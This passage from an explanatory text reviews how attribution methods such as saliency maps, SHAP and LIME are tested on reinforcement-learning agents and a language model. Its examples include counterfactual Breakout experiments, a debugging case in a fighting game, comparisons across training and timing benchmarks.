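This test can reveal that a method is bad, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good, because a program that drew a new random map every time would pass easily.

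### Planting a known answer

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model whose workings they know, so that they have a correct answer to compare against. For example, they can check each attribution against a readable policy such as the MountainCar formulas. For image classifiers, they sometimes add artificial marks to the training pictures that a perfect classifier has to use. Huber and colleagues point out that this is hard to do for agents, because there is no ready-made dataset to alter and it is unclear how a long-term strategy should respond to an artificial mark. A method that works on a simple model may also fail on a deep network, where features may interact in ways that they don't in the simple model.

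Puri and colleagues asked chess experts to mark the important pieces in a set of puzzles and compared their choices with the saliency maps of a chess program. This comparison measures how well the maps agree with human judgement, which is a poor substitute for a known answer. If the program found the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map should differ from the experts' choices.

### When attribution methods agree with each other

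Engineers often run several explanation tools on one agent. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026) applies SHAP, LIME and a gradient-based method to 80 test cases of an agent that defends vehicle networks, to check that its choices rest on real threat reasoning and not on spurious correlations. It reports that LIME's coefficients show belief-related features contributing consistently to the choice of action, and that the SHAP values of these features vary smoothly with the strength of the agent's beliefs. These results show how the agent's outputs vary, but they don't rule out spurious correlations, because any that the network uses would also show up consistently in every tool.

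Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested directly whether agreement is good evidence. They used GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model whose internal activity another network had broken down into 32,768 features. They trained a classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews from these features and explained the classifier with SHAP and two gradient-based methods. Then they raised 116 of the features one by one inside the language model and measured how much each change shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

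For a classifier with a small neural network, the three methods ranked the features fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but this agreement was a poor indicator of what the features do. SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28, and its correlation with their direction was −0.16, which was not significantly different from zero.

The study's design weakens the result as evidence against SHAP, because SHAP explained the classifier while the researchers measured effects in the language model. If the two use a feature differently, correct SHAP values for the classifier will not match the measured effects.

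These SHAP scores were also averaged over 2,000 sentences with their signs kept, so positive and negative values could cancel. For a linear classifier, such an average is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is small and its sign is largely due to chance. That probably explains why SHAP had no correlation with the direction of the effects in that test (−0.05), while the classifier's raw weights had a correlation of 0.41. Beechey and colleagues proved that the same cancellation occurs for agents. SHAP values for single sentences matched the direction of the effects better than the averages did.

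Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences themselves, so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the affected features well above chance (0.79, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted the only opinionated word, SHAP did no better than chance (0.52). If this carries over to agents, attributions would be better at explaining why a car braked when a lorry appeared than why it sped up once the lorry had gone. The study covers only one model and one task, so applying its results to agents is speculative.

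### Changing the game and watching the agent

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents, across 11 papers, that rested on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with any further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then tested a famous claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. Saliency maps light up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel on the other side of the screen should light up too. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall in a version of the game that let them move objects. The bright area did not follow the tunnel, even when they also mirrored the ball and the paddle.

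The experiment refutes the general claim for this agent, but it does not show that the original map was wrong. The network may have responded to that part of that frame, perhaps because it had learned something about tunnels on only one side. Huber and colleagues make this point too. When such a claim fails, the map may be wrong, or the person may have misinterpreted it.

Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses and stating each hypothesis so that an experiment could prove it false. "The agent mistook the diver for an enemy" fails this standard because it is unclear what observation would count against it. Running the experiments requires a simulator whose state can be edited, and even then an edit may change more than the feature being tested. For instance, moving the paddle also changes its distance from the ball.

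At the game company NetEase, an attribution helped engineers correct their agents' behavior. In the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint, expert players follow a basic attack immediately with a special skill, but the company's agents kept making the basic attack twice before using the skill. Xiong and colleagues used TabularSHAP to explain the second attack and found that the main factor against using the skill was an input marking it as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a bug that stopped the program from registering, after an attack, that the character was still on the ground. After they fixed it, the agents learned the expert combination.

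The repair confirms the diagnosis in a way that no fidelity score could. But it is a single success, reported by the method's designers, and the fault lay in an input with an obvious meaning.

### SHAP and LIME at two stages of training

Most tests explain an agent only after training has finished. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) instead compares explanations of an agent at training episodes 10 and 25. The agent attacks a simulated computer network, and the explanations cover its preference for one action, probing a machine to check whether it runs Linux.

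At episode 10, both SHAP and LIME gave small values spread over many features. At episode 25, both gave a large positive value to earlier successful Linux probes and negative values to failures. LIME also attributed an early contribution to successful Windows probes. Over the same period, the range of the network's action scores widened from between about −0.75 and 0.5 to between about −7 and 7.5, and the Linux probe scored highest.

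Goel and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME have low diagnostic value because each explanation is a snapshot and cannot detect a change of phase or an unstable training run. They give a high rating to their own framework, which tracks signals such as Q-values and prediction errors throughout training. These ratings are their judgement, and they did not measure the fidelity of any method. Their charts show SHAP and LIME explanations changing as the policy settles. An engineer who computed these explanations every few episodes would see much of that change, although this would take more computation.

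Their stronger evidence comes from a different experiment in the largest network they simulated. Between episodes 19 and 25, the agent's choices became almost deterministic while its reward was still improving. The reward then collapsed, and from episode 28 the agent preferred the same action for the rest of training. Tracking how evenly the policy spread its probability over the actions gave an earlier warning than tracking the reward. A SHAP chart for one decision is not designed to show this, but it would have been a sensible next step for finding out which inputs kept the agent stuck.

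### Asking people to predict the agent

In the remaining kind of test, people see explanations and then predict what the agent will do or pick out a faulty agent. Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft study, described earlier, is an example. Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people recognise agents that have learned to rely on the wrong things.

Such studies are the only direct evidence that an explanation helps people. They are weaker evidence of fidelity, because an explanation can lead people to the right prediction for the wrong reason, as the earlier tree that tests the wipers might. Xiong and colleagues warn that relying too much on human ratings rewards explanations for being persuasive, and Huber and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity by computer before recruiting participants.

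### Speed

An operator can have explanations while the agent is working only if the method runs fast enough. In Xiong and colleagues' benchmark, all seven methods took less than 0.15 seconds per state on a desktop computer for the lunar lander, which has eight features. For the basketball game, which has 520 features, LIME and GradientSHAP took about 10 seconds, while TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds.

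On Atari frames, LIME's speed depended mostly on how finely it divided the picture. In Huber and colleagues' tests, one way of dividing it took at most 3.87 seconds per map and another took up to 33.64 seconds. Covering the frame with black squares took about 11 seconds when the squares were one pixel wide and 2.8 seconds when they were two pixels wide.

TabularSHAP is fast because it explains trees instead of the network. The ship-docking study mentioned earlier also uses a tree for its explanations. Its linear model tree has a linear formula in each leaf and runs alongside the network that steers the ship. At each moment the program only has to find the right leaf, where the formula's weights give a contribution for every feature and every thruster setting. As with any surrogate, the explanation is only as accurate as the tree's imitation of the network.
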